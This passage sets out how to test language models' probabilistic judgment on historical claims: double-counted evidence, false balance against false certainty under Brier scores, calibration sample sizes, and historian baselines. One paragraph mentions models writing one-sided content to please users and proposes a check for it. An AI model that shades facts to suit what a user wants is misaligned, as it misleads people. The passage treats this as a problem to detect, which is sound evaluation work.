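Suppose a model raises its probability for a claim from 50% to 78% after reading an independent witness's report, which should have a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The implied ratio is (0.78 ÷ 0.22) ÷ 1 = 3.5, which is correct. If the model then moves to 88% after reading an encyclopedia that only repeats the witness, the implied ratio is 2.1 when it should be 1. The model has counted the same witness twice, even if its final answer is correct.

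The final probabilities also need a score. The Brier reward from the previous section is a good start, but by itself it can miss the difference between two opposite faults, false balance and false certainty. Suppose the evidence supports one side with 95% probability in half of a test's cases (the clear cases) and is evenly split in the other half (the open cases). A model shows false balance if it answers close to 50% in a clear case, and false certainty if it answers 90% or more in an open one.

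| Model | False balance in clear cases | False certainty in open cases | Average Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Always 95% sure, and picks the better side in clear cases | 0% | 100% | 0.75 |
| States the probability the evidence supports | 0% | 0% | 0.85 |

The first two models get the same reward, even though one is useless for questions about the Titanic and the other would mislead people about Haymarket. A test should therefore report both error rates alongside the overall score.

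A test of a model's judgment needs enough cases to measure calibration. If a model states 90% confidence for 40 claims and only 30 are true, it is overconfident by 15 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. To detect a gap of 5 points with similar reliability, researchers would need about 360 claims at that confidence level. Invented cases help because researchers can compare the model's probability directly with the one they calculated.

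A good probability is little help if the written answer conveys a different level of certainty. OER Project (2026) observes that historians signal doubt with footnotes and words such as "possibly" and "might," which AI responses rarely contain. To test whether an answer conveys the right level of certainty, people who haven't seen the model's probability could read the answer and estimate how sure it sounds. This is a better test than counting words of doubt, since a model can add "possibly" to everything. If the model states 95% and readers estimate 60%, the prose has created a false balance that checking only the probability would miss.

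The results from HistoricalMisinfo suggest that researchers should ask for the same facts in several formats, because models did worst on social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches. If a user asks for a one-sided speech, researchers should then ask the model plainly what happened. The answer would show whether the model has the facts wrong or was only writing what the user wanted.

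Historians should write the packets, and other historians should answer them with the same documents and the same time to look things up as the models have. If those historians disagree about a real case, the test should score the model against the spread of their answers. If later evidence has settled the dispute, the test should score the model against that evidence instead.

As in training, the results would depend on how often the official records in the packets are right. Researchers could include equal numbers of cases with right and wrong records, report the results for each group separately, and then weight them to match how often records of that type are wrong in practice.

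Any fixed set of real cases will eventually leak into training text, but researchers could keep producing new ones from archives, which regularly open or digitize collections that nobody has studied closely. Before an archive releases a collection, researchers could give models and historians the accounts already available and record the probabilities they assign to specific claims. They could then check those claims against the collection.
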